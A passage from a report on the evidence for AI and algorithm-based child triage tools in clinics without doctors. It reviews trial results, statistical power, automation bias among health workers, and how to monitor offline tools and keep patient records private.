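| Referred children | Number | Reached or entered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| TIMCI, usual care | 154 | 20 (13%) |
| TIMCI, tool groups, low oxygen | 95 | 24 (25%) |
| TIMCI, Kenya and Senegal, low oxygen | 34 | 8 (24%) |
| ePOCT+ trial in Tanzania, both groups | 292 | 54 (18%) |
| ePOCT+ trial in Rwanda, all periods | 1,104 | 124 (11%) |

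The rows are not strictly comparable. TIMCI counted any visit to a hospital, while the ePOCT+ trials counted only admissions, so the last two rows leave out children whom the hospital examined and sent home. All the figures rely mainly on caregivers' reports. In Malawi, where researchers matched clinic and hospital records, 55% of referred children had arrived, so completion is often low but not always.

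Families stay away from the hospital because the journey is expensive and difficult, because they expect poor care there, and because mothers often cannot decide alone. Help with transport may not be enough. Beynon and colleagues cite a project in Bangladesh in which 81% of caregivers of children with severe pneumonia declined referral despite an offer of logistical support. They also cite an Indian study in which 76% of referred children with low oxygen completed the journey.

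### ePOCT+: fewer antibiotics and similar recovery

The trials of ePOCT+ had a different main aim, to cut unnecessary antibiotics without harming children. In Tanzania, Tan and colleagues gave 20 facilities the algorithm together with blood tests, oximeters and regular mentoring, while 20 others continued with usual care. The facilities recorded 44,306 consultations over 11 months. According to the staff's own entries, they prescribed antibiotics in 23.2% of consultations with the tool and 70.1% without it. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children* reports that a companion study, in which observers watched consultations, found 37.3% with the tool and 76.4% without it.

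The researchers assessed safety with a non-inferiority design, which tests whether the new approach is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. They expected 3% of children in usual care to be still unwell after a week or to have had an unplanned hospital admission, and they set the margin at a 30% relative increase, to 3.9%. The observed rates were 3.7% with the tool and 3.8% without it. The adjusted relative risk was 0.97, and the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval was 1.10, below the margin of 1.3.

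This is good evidence that children with ordinary illnesses recovered as well with fewer antibiotics. It is much weaker evidence on missed emergencies, because most of the failures were children who had not improved. Nine children died in the tool group and 11 in the usual-care group. Another measure was hospital admission at least a day later without a referral, which happened to 57 children in the tool group and 50 in the usual-care group.

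In Rwanda, Kulinkina and colleagues used a staged rollout without randomisation. Sixteen health centres used ePOCT+ from the start, and 16 others gave usual care for five months before switching to it. Among completed records, staff prescribed antibiotics in 70.5% of consultations at the centres giving usual care, 24.5% at the centres that used the tool from the start, and 27.5% at the usual-care centres after they switched. The difference between the first two figures remains large if every incomplete record counts as a prescription, at 80.0% against 43.3%. Recovery was also within the 30% margin.

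The outcomes that matter most for triage looked worse in the centres that started first.

| | Tool from the start, first five months | Waiting centres, usual care | Waiting centres after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 6.6% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Admitted on the day of the visit or the next day | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Died, or admitted later without a referral | 0.66% | 0.36% | 0.58% |

After adjustment, the severe outcomes in the last row were 1.88 times as common in the centres with the tool as in the waiting centres (confidence interval 1.11 to 3.15). Kulinkina and colleagues think the centres that started first probably had sicker patients to begin with. Their main reason is that severe outcomes did not increase significantly when the waiting centres switched to the tool. They add that most of the children admitted later without a referral had recovered or improved by the time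 of the follow-up call.

The Tanzanian trial, which randomised facilities, supports this explanation. Late admissions without a referral were only 1.14 times as common with the tool, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.69. But the Rwandan before-and-after comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. Severe outcomes in the waiting centres rose from 0.36% to 0.58% after the switch, a ratio of 1.64 with an interval from 0.94 to 2.85. This could be chance or a real and substantial increase. The researchers point out that the centres that started first recorded more severe diagnoses, but this is weak evidence of sicker patients, because ePOCT+ made staff record such diagnoses far more often. If the team had assigned the centres by lot, initial differences between the groups would be a less likely explanation.

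*Impact of digital clinical decision support on quality of care* evaluated ALMANACH, another rule-based algorithm that works offline, in seven health facilities in Somalia. Observers who were also helping to introduce the tool watched 611 consultations before it arrived and 639 afterwards. Antibiotic prescribing fell from 58.1% to 16.0%. Staff referred no children before and 13 afterwards, nine of them urgently. Three of those nine families refused to go. Nobody followed up the children, so the study cannot show whether they did better, and staff may have worked more carefully because they were being watched.

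### AI Consult: a language model in live care

AI Consult is a cloud tool that Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built into its electronic record system. When a clinical officer finishes part of a patient's record, the language model GPT-4o checks it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. At 16 clinics, Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have the tool and 51 to work without it.

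Callers followed up by phone on days 3 and 14, and family physicians then decided which patients had suffered a treatment failure. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, a missed diagnosis and death.

Failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. On these totals the tool looks slightly worse. Yet the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which means that the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. Both can be true because the two groups of patients were spread differently over the clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows how this works:

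| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Clinic B | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients attended clinic A, where failure is more common with or without the tool. Within each clinic, the odds ratio is about 0.79. In the real trial, the Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients seen with the tool and 8.6% of those seen without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% and 13%, respectively. The statistical model allowed for such differences between clinics. It also allowed for differences between clinical officers, so that a few officers with many failures would not dominate the result.

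The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it does not establish a benefit. Its confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have nearly halved the odds of failure or raised them slightly. The researchers estimate between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Their estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's result towards the average, so the 14 results are not independent evidence of a benefit. They designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from any advice tool.

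Several things could have hidden a modest benefit. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other. A configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so there is less to improve than in an ordinary public clinic. Officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of the red alerts that experts reviewed.

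The researchers excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral when they arrived, probably because waiting for written consent would have delayed their care. The trial therefore cannot show whether the tool speeds up or delays emergency care. It could still include patients whose severe illness nobody had noticed on arrival, and they are the most at risk of under-triage.

An earlier study of the same tool looked much more favourable. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool at 15 Penda clinics. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the model. Independent physicians reviewing a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14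 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

Errors in records are easier to reduce than treatment failures. AI Consult comments on what the clinician has written, which encourages fuller notes, and these can be rated higher even if the patient's examination and drug are the same. Part of the improvement is probably real, but many errors do no lasting harm because most illnesses in primary care get better anyway. In the randomised trial, physicians also rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the tool group's records clearly higher, but treatment failure did not differ significantly. Taken at face value, the two studies suggest about 72 fewer treatment errors and five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 visits.

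### Why rare harms need so many patients

For a triage tool, the worst outcomes are death and late admission to hospital, which are rare in primary care. In the AI Consult trial, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or entered hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval was 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool might have cut the odds of these events by 70% or almost doubled them. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the lack of a difference is not evidence of equal safety.

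This is because a trial's ability to detect a difference depends mostly on how many events occur. Suppose the event rate is *p*₁ with usual care and *p*₂ with the tool. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² patients. The table gives the total number of patients in both groups, before any allowance for clustering.

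| Event rate with usual care | Tool doubles it | Tool halves it | Tool cuts it by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (treatment failure, AI Consult) | 2,300 | 4,600 | 21,600 |
| 0.35% (death or admission, AI Consult) | 13,400 | 26,800 | 125,000 |
| 0.14% (severe complications, older children in TIMCI) | 33,500 | 67,100 | 313,000 |

Simulations for the Kenyan trial also showed that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers and their partners decided not to extend the trial. Allowing for clustering by the factor of 1.5 used in their plan raises the 125,000 to about 188,000. In TIMCI, the event rate was 0.14% instead of the expected 1.1%, so detecting a 30% fall would have taken about eight times as many children as planned.

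A trial needs far fewer patients to detect a doubling of harm than to detect a modest change. A trial of moderate size can therefore rule out a disastrous tool, but it cannot show whether a tool is slightly safer or slightly more dangerous than usual care.

### What the trials imply for an offline AI tool

The rule-based trials show that nurses will use an offline tablet in most consultations, at least while a project supplies equipment and mentoring. In Tanzania, staff completed 76% of consultations with ePOCT+, even though research assistants reported IT problems on 7.3% of working days and power cuts on 6.1%. An offline AI tool could probably reach similar use if it is as quick, but that would not show that its advice is as safe. Clinicians wrote and reviewed the rules in ePOCT+, while a small language model can make errors that nobody anticipated.

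AI Consult's technology is more similar to an offline triage tool's, but it differs more in almost every other way. Its model ran on a server, its users had three years of clinical training, and its clinics were urban and well managed. Agweyu and colleagues expect that a tool might help more where care is worse. That is plausible, but a model small enough for a phone also gives worse advice, and a village health worker is less able to spot its mistakes. Because these differences could make an offline tool either more or less helpful, the Kenyan result is a poor guide even to whether it would help or harm patients.

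Poor access to hospital limits how many lives the tool can save, however accurate it is. In an illustrative example, 100 of 10,000 sick children are severely ill. Staff refer 50 of those 100 without the tool and 85 with it, and hospital care cuts the risk of death from 10% to 5%.

| | 20% of referred children reach hospital | 80% of referred children reach hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill children in hospital, without and with the tool | 10 and 17 | 40 and 68 |
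| Expected deaths, without and with the tool | 9.5 and 9.15 | 8.0 and 6.6 |
| Children a trial would need to detect the fall in deaths | About 24 million | About 1.2 million |

With 20% completion, an excellent tool would prevent about one death for every 29,000 children. With 80% completion, it would prevent four times as many. A ministry with 20% completion would probably save more children by paying for transport and oxygen than by improving the tool. It could also include both approaches in the trial, for example by giving half the clinics the tool and transport money and the other half only transport money.

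No ministry can run a trial of 24 million children, so the main outcome has to be an earlier step in care. A good choice is the share of severely ill children who receive the right care within 24 hours, either in hospital or, if the family cannot go, as full treatment at the clinic. The share whom staff refer is a simpler outcome. Before allowing for clustering, detecting a rise in that share from 50% to 85% would take about 5,000 children, and detecting a rise to 65% would take about 33,000. Researchers would have to identify the severely ill children independently of the tool, as in a silent run.

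A randomised, staged rollout delays the tool only in clinics that would have waited anyway. It also protects patients against harm that a silent run cannot reveal, such as nurses no longer examining children because the screen looks reassuring. The model may still be out of date by the time the results appear, as happened in Kenya. The case for skipping the trial is strongest for a rule-based algorithm close to one that has already passed a large trial, and weakest for an on-device language model.

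Before the rollout starts, an independent board should set the threshold for pausing it. The Kenyan trial had such a board, which reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend a suspension. For an offline tool, the board would have to rely on follow-up calls, because the tablets may not synchronise for weeks.

Suppose 0.35% of children usually die or are admitted to hospital, and the first ten clinics see 5,000 children with the tool. The board would expect 17 or 18 deaths or admissions and could pause the rollout at 30. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would trigger a pause less than once in 200 rollouts. If the tool doubled the rate, the board would pause the rollout about four times in five. These figures ignore clustering and depend on the board knowing the usual rate, which it should update each month with data from the waiting clinics. If the tool is meant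 to increase prompt referral, the board should count only deaths and admissions after the day of the visit, because same-day admissions could otherwise trigger a pause even if the tool worked well.

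## What health workers can check, and what they miss

Researchers often respond to worries about AI errors by noting that a person reads the advice before acting on it. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) interviewed users of AI Consult, the cloud language model in Penda Health's Kenyan clinics, and concluded that such tools still need a "human in the loop", a person who can reject the output before it affects a patient. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) studied a newborn-care tool in two Kenyan public facilities and described it as human-supervised in their title, *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support*. In a clinic without a doctor, the supervisor is a nurse or community health worker, and the ministry bought the tool because such workers often miss serious illness.

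To stop an error, the worker has to examine the child, enter the findings, read the advice, judge it and act on that judgement. Workers fail at each of these steps at measurable rates.

### Examining the child

In Tanzania, clinically trained observers sat in on 450 consultations with sick children, half of them in facilities that used the rule-based ePOCT+. The gap in major IMCI symptoms and signs assessed, 46.4% with the tool against 26.3% without it, narrowed to 15 percentage points after adjustment (confidence interval 5 to 25). *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* also breaks this average down by sign:

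| Staff checked | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 17% | 57% |
| Arm circumference, for malnutrition | 2% | 65% |
| Pallor | 6% | 32% |
| Convulsions | 7% | 33% |
| Unable to drink or breastfeed | 21% | 48% |
| Vomits everything | 18% | 36% |
| Breathing rate, where relevant | 8% | 29% |

Only the differences in weight, arm circumference and pallor were statistically significant. (The study's abstract lists height instead of arm circumference, but staff measured height in only 1.3% of consultations with the tool.) Facilities varied so much that chance could explain the apparently large increases for danger signs. Among 166 feverish children seen with the tool, staff tested only two for a stiff neck. They used the oximeter, which the project had supplied, on 15% of the children who needed it.

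The researchers point out that a smiling, playing child with a runny nose is very unlikely to have a danger sign, so an experienced worker may reasonably skip some questions. This is a fair reason to skip questions about lethargy or laboured breathing, which a worker can see. But a convulsion the night before leaves no visible trace by morning, so the worker will learn of it only by asking or if the mother mentions it.

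### Entering the findings

ePOCT+ required an answer about convulsions before the worker could continue. Staff used the tool from start to finish in 213 of the 225 observed consultations, but observers saw them ask about convulsions in only 75. In at least 138 consultations, therefore, the worker entered an answer without asking the question. Some mothers may have volunteered the information, but many of the answers were probably guesses. When the worker later reviews the advice to send the child home, one of the reasons for it will be that guess.

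Arm circumference, the measurement that improved most, was optional in the tool. Staff can fill in a compulsory field without examining the child.

Free-text notes cause similar problems for language models. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from Penda's clinics, dated July to September 2024. Clinical officers were then using an early version of AI Consult that gave advice only if they pressed a button. The reviewers rated 23% of the officers' first notes as inadequate or in need of significant improvement. They found a safety concern in 14% of the high-quality notes and 63% of the worst ones.

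The model invented or misread something in 3.4% of its answers. It expanded "FGC", an officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision", and it flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. A local clinician can easily spot these mistakes. Omissions are harder to notice, as when the model failed to suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen.

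### Reading the advice

Use of the same early version rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Obong'o and colleagues found that officers tended to skip it when a case looked familiar, and they warn that clinicians' overconfidence will undermine tools that wait for a request. This is a serious weakness in triage, because a child whose illness everybody overlooks usually looks like an ordinary case. Penda's next version checked every record automatically.

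Busy staff also prefer short answers, choosing a one-paragraph summary in 61% of requests and the full consultation in 15%. An offline triage tool should therefore put the recommended action in the first line, since many users will probably read nothing else.

Users' ratings are a poor guide to safety. Officers rated 31% of the answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up. The physicians reviewed answers from an overlapping period and found a potentially harmful recommendation in 7.8% of them. The samples differ because the physicians reviewed only full consultations, but that alone cannot explain so large a difference.

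### Judging the advice

The randomised trial of the automatic version found no significant reduction in treatment failure, but it provides the best evidence on how clinicians respond to warnings. Six family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

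The physicians judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions to be unjustified. Officers had followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, so in at least 521 of the unjustified decisions they had followed it only partly or not at all. Some of these officers may have had good reasons they did not write down, such as having seen the child drink. The review covered only red alerts, so it cannot show how often the tool gave a green signal for a patient in danger.

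Alastair Denniston, a member of the trial team, argues in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that AI can enter clinical work safely "without undermining patient trust or clinician autonomy". The officers remained free to make their own decisions, but they often ignored good advice.

The study of the early version suggests that officers adopt bad advice more often than good advice. Of 115 potentially harmful recommendations, they adopted 25 fully and 42 partly, or 58%. Where their own first notes contained a risk, the advice led them to remove or reduce it in only 22% of cases. This does not necessarily mean that officers prefer bad advice, because following it often required no change. An audit of the 37 outputs with major safety concerns found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment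 that the officer had already chosen, whereas following good advice meant changing the plan. A single reviewer flagged ten of the 37, and follow-up found no patient who had come to harm.

The same inertia would affect triage. If a nurse thinks a feverish two-year-old can go home and the tool gives the same recommendation, nothing on the screen will prompt her to check again.

In an illustrative example, a tool advises referring 85 of 100 severely ill children and sending the other 15 home. Health workers in the example respond to the tool as Penda's officers responded to AI Consult, ignoring 23% of correct warnings and rejecting 42% of harmful advice.

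| Tool's advice | Children | Referred after the worker's check | Sent home after the worker's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer | 85 | 65 | 20 |
| Send home | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 71 | 29 |

The worker's check adds referrals for six children the tool missed but cancels 20 correct referrals. Even a worker who caught all 15 of the tool's misses would refer only 80 of the children who need it if they still rejected those 20, fewer than the tool alone. If workers reject 42% of the wrong advice, they have to follow about 93% of the correct referrals before their check adds more correct referrals than it removes.

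AI Consult's alerts mostly concerned diagnosis and drugs. Workers may follow referral advice more readily than those alerts, or less readily where the hospital is far away. The example also leaves out the needless referrals that a good worker would prevent. Still, studies elsewhere have found the same pattern. Medical Economics reports that where AI alone outperformed humans, adding a human to check its work lowered performance.

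A health worker is still needed to examine the child. The tool should let the worker refer any child it would send home, but require the worker to record a reason and, where possible, speak to a colleague before sending home a child it would refer.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to miss what it does not mention. The most relevant randomised trials come from Pakistan, although their participants were physicians. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's normal recommendations, and the other half a set with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

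Physicians offered the correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The loss was probably about twice as large on the three altered cases, because the other three contained no planted errors. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted it.

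But correct advice can help a great deal. In another randomised trial, reported by LUMS, a university in Lahore, 58 Pakistani physicians scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources. A tool that is usually right can therefore improve care overall while making its users worse at the cases it gets wrong.

An AI tool's rare mistakes may be more dangerous because it is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

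People with less training seem more likely to accept wrong AI output. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small breast imaging simulation, more training strongly protected readers against wrong estimates. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that users defer more when the output is harder to check. Both conditions apply to a nurse with no laboratory and nobody to ask.

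None of these experiments tested nurses or community health workers, and all used prepared cases instead of patients in a clinic. Workers in a village may defer to the tool more than the physicians did, or they may ignore it more often because the patient in front of them seems well. The Rwandan silent run by Menon and colleagues will not settle this, because its community health workers never see the model's advice.

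### Losing skills or never learning them

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes three risks to a clinician's skills. Deskilling is losing a skill the clinician already had. Never-skilling is failing to develop a skill because the AI did the work through which people normally learn it. Mis-skilling is learning the tool's mistakes.

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from a study of Polish specialists who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. According to Scientific American, they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before they began using an AI tool. Afterward, they found one in about 22% of the examinations they did without the tool. The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* notes that the study was observational and that the number of colonoscopies had roughly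 doubled, so fatigue or haste could explain some of the drop.

Never-skilling is probably the larger risk for community health workers, many of whom have had little clinical training. A worker who has always relied on the tablet's prompt to ask about convulsions may not think to ask when the battery is flat. But eight of the staff interviewed at Penda found AI Consult useful for learning. Obong'o and colleagues did not study dependence.

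A staged rollout offers a cheap way to measure whether using the tool weakens workers' own assessment skills. Every few months, workers in clinics with and without the tool could assess the same ten filmed children unaided. If scores fell behind in the clinics with the tool, the programme could schedule regular practice without it.

### Acting on the judgement

A nurse who correctly overrules the tool still has to treat the child at the clinic or persuade the family to travel. If the nurse and the tool are both wrong, the caregiver is the last protection and may notice that the child is getting worse. In 7.6% of the Tanzanian consultations with ePOCT+ and 5.8% of those without it, staff explained which danger signs should bring the family back. A triage tool could show these signs as pictures before the worker can close a home-care case, though staff may skip that screen as they skipped the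 questions.

### Designing the check for clinics without a doctor

*From model failure to system harm* reviews research on meaningful oversight and concludes that, beyond being present, a clinician needs the knowledge to question the advice, time to think, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. A tool can supply some of these, but few of the possible measures have been tested in trials, and none in the kind of clinic where offline triage tools will be used.

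Randomised evidence supports warning health workers about doubtful advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other language models produced the ratings, and a cheap phone could not run them all. A phone could instead run the fixed danger-sign rules and warn the worker when they conflict with the model's answer, but nobody has tested whether that works as well as the ratings.

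If the tool shows the findings behind its advice, the worker can check them at the bedside. For the two-year-old, the screen could show "Care at home. Drinks: yes. Vomits everything: no. Convulsions: not asked. Breathing rate: 38, estimated." ePOCT+ already let staff estimate the breathing rate, so the tool would only need to label estimates and add a "not asked" button. The tool should then withhold the home-care advice until somebody has asked about convulsions.

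Most research concerns explanations of the AI's reasoning, and the results conflict. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which step-by-step reasoning helped physicians most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. A plain list of what the worker entered is easier to check than step-by-step reasoning or a list of diagnoses, but neither study tested one.

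MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* also reports that people who saw an AI explanation before making their own diagnosis tended to defer to the AI more. MIT suggests asking for the user's hypothesis first, though this is an untested idea. In a triage tool, the nurse could tap "refer", "treat here" or "home" before the advice appears, and the tool could recommend referral if either it or the nurse chose that option. In the earlier silent-run example with 203 severe cases, this rule would refer 190 of them, compared with 180 for the tool alone. It would also include every needless referral that either would have made. A nurse in a hurry may tap "home" every time, so supervisors should look for workers whose first ratings never vary.

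A phone call to a clinician could replace the missing doctor for a few children, provided the list of reasons is short. It might include:

- a worker who wants to send home a child whom the tool would refer
- a family that refuses referral
- a child who returns sicker from the same illness
- a severe sign that the worker cannot measure.

If 30 clinics each see 40 sick children a day and 5% of the children meet these criteria, one phone line would receive 60 calls a day. At ten minutes each, the calls would take ten hours of a clinician's time. If 20% of the children meet the criteria, the calls would take 40 hours. The worker should report the findings before the tool's advice, so that any mistake in that advice does not influence the clinician's first judgment. Where there is no phone signal, the default has to be referral.

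None of the trials described here tested such a list, and a tool may lead workers to make fewer calls than they would have without it. At Penda, 13 of the staff interviewed felt that AI Consult had cut the time they spent seeking second opinions from colleagues, which they counted as an advantage. But unlike AI Consult, a colleague can come in and look at the patient.

Supervision visits were one part of the Tanzanian package, so their separate effect is unknown. Mentors visited every two or three months and contacted staff by phone or group message three or four times a month. They concentrated on antibiotics and on getting staff to use the tool. Antibiotic prescribing halved, but staff still rarely asked most danger-sign questions. The tool also discouraged antibiotics, but the result suggests that mentors should watch whether staff ask the questions the mentors want asked.

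A supervisor can find out whether a worker skips danger-sign questions by watching a few consultations, because every sick child needs those questions. If a worker skips the question about convulsions with one child in three, a supervisor who watches five consultations has an 87% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Staff behave better when someone is watching, so they probably skip questions more often when unobserved. Staff used ePOCT+ throughout the consultation in 95% of observed visits, compared with 76% uptake in the wider trial. With the same tool, the three best facilities assessed at least 60% of the major signs and the three worst assessed less than 30%, so supervisors should start with the weakest clinics.

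## Monitoring without a live data connection

A supervisor may watch only a few consultations in each clinic in a year. The programme learns about the rest from the tablets' records, which may arrive weeks late, and from any news of the children after they go home. The trials hired research staff to collect this information. A ministry that runs an offline tool in a hundred clinics will have far fewer people, so it needs records that a small staff can collect and a realistic idea of which harms it can detect from them. Experience so far comes mostly from rule-based tools, above all ePOCT+ in Rwanda and Tanzania.

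### What the tablet should record

For the feverish two-year-old, the tablet would store the following:

| Item | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, and how the nurse got them | Breathing rate 38, estimated; convulsions: not asked | Separates measurements from guesses |
| Advice | "Care at home", exactly as the screen showed it | Shows what the nurse read |
| Version | A code for the model, prompt, thresholds, guideline files, app and device type | Links a fault to every clinic that has the same version |
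| Nurse's decision | Referred; reason: "mother says he is much worse" | Shows where staff overrule the tool |
| Running number and time | Record 1,407, 10:42 | Reveals missing records |

A reviewer who has the findings and the version can recreate a rule-based algorithm's advice later, but not always a language model's. A language model's log therefore has to include the full text and any guideline passages the app retrieved. This takes little space, about 14 megabytes a year for a clinic that sees 236 children a month, if each record needs five kilobytes.

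A complete record does not prove that anyone examined the child, because staff can fill in answers to questions they never asked, as observers saw in Tanzania. In early tests of the app, Tan and colleagues found that clinicians who had not taken a measurement could not continue. The team then let them enter an estimate, with a warning, both to discourage invented values and to find out which staff needed mentoring. Because the app labels these estimates, a supervisor can calculate the share of each worker's breathing rates that were estimated. A worker who counts breaths for a full minute will record values such as 37, 41 and 44 as well as 40, so a long run of exactly 30 or 40 suggests guessing.

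An emergency can also interrupt the record. In the same tests, somebody brought in a convulsing child during another consultation. The clinician put the tablet aside and gave the wrong type and dose of antibiotic. In response, Tan and colleagues added a button that opens the emergency guidance from any screen. In a triage tool, that button should also create a record, even if the nurse fills in nothing else until the child is stable.

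### How the records reach the programme

Most offline tools queue records and send them when they find a connection. Okenla and colleagues tested this with HelpMum's on-device language model, and the server confirmed receipt in 46 of 47 measurements. This was a small technical test without patients, and the true failure rate could be as high as 11%. The tablet should therefore keep every record until the server confirms it, and the server should recognise duplicate records.

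ePOCT+ runs on software that the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute (Swiss TPH) and its partners developed. According to Swiss TPH, a small local server in the clinic lets the tablets communicate with one another, and the records go to a national database with a separate program for monitoring them. In the Tanzanian trial, Tan and colleagues gave each facility a router, an internet connection and, where needed, batteries or solar power. The advice did not depend on the connection, but the monitoring did, and a ministry that buys only the tablets will not get the same data.

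Where there is no signal, a supervisor can copy the records during a visit, so the delay depends on how often visits take place. If a faulty version of the tool arrives just after a visit and the next visit is three months away, the clinic will see about 700 children before anyone outside the clinic can read the records.

A paper tally can cover part of this gap. At the end of each day, the nurse writes down how many sick children came, how many the tool assessed, how many it advised referring and how many the staff referred. Once a week, someone sends the totals by text message from the nearest place with a signal. The tally has to be short. Staff in Rwanda already kept paper registers and insurance forms alongside the app, and Kulinkina and colleagues blame this duplication for some of the consultations that staff never completed on the tablet.

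### Keeping patients' details private

Monitoring rarely requires patients' names. The clinical record can leave the clinic under a random number, while the list linking numbers to names and phone numbers stays there. A supervisor who needs to find a particular child can look up the number at the clinic. The numbers stamped into Malawian health books worked similarly.

A neighbour may be able to identify a child from a date, a village and a rare diagnosis, even after names are removed from the record. Nurses may also type names into a language model's text box. Reports that leave the health ministry should therefore contain only totals, with very small counts merged. Swiss TPH keeps the medical data in the country where staff collected it.

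Access to records also needs limits. *How to implement the framework for the elimination of mother-to-child transmission* describes an offline record system for scattered rural communities in South America's Gran Chaco. Each user has a password, some users can only read records while others can add to them, and the system logs every action. Tablets should also encrypt what they store, because a lost one may hold weeks of unsent records.

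The logs track nurses as well as patients. If managers use them to punish staff, nurses will learn to enter whatever looks good, and the programme will lose the information it most needs. Staff should know who reads the records, and a nurse who reports having skipped a question should get help.

### Who reads the records

Programmes often collect far more data than anybody looks at, so each check needs a named reader. This is one possible schedule:

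| Reader | How often | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet itself | Every child | Any recorded danger sign without urgent referral advice |
| Nurse in charge of the clinic | Weekly | The paper tally against the tablet's count; referred children whose outcome nobody knows |
| District supervisor | Every one or two months, at the clinic | Overruled referrals, unexpected returns, a sample of records |
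| National team | Monthly | Trends by version and device type; clinics that have not reported |
| Clinicians from outside the programme | Monthly | Severely ill hospital patients, traced back to their triage |

The visits are roughly as frequent as those in the large projects. *The Tools for Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (TIMCI) study protocol* (Beynon, Langet and colleagues, 2024) planned visits every two months in India, monthly in Tanzania and quarterly in Senegal. In Kenya, a local child-health officer would visit monthly and a larger team quarterly. The project also produced weekly summaries of how often staff used the new devices.

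Nobody knows which monitoring frequency is best. Veeva's *impact of a real time mentoring tool on antibiotic prescription* describes a trial comparing a data-based mentoring tool for ePOCT+ with routine mentoring (at least one message every two weeks and one visit every two months). The trial concerns antibiotics, so we will learn little from it about missed emergencies.

Showing staff their own figures probably helps only a little. Garzón-Orjuela, Parveen and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Interactive Dashboards to Optimise Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, reviewed ten studies, seven of which found a slight fall in prescribing. They concluded that offering a dashboard may not be enough by itself. The case for dashboards is even weaker in triage, because a nurse can see how often she prescribes antibiotics and change it, but she cannot act on missed cases that the dashboard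 does not contain.

### Rwanda's follow-up system and dashboard

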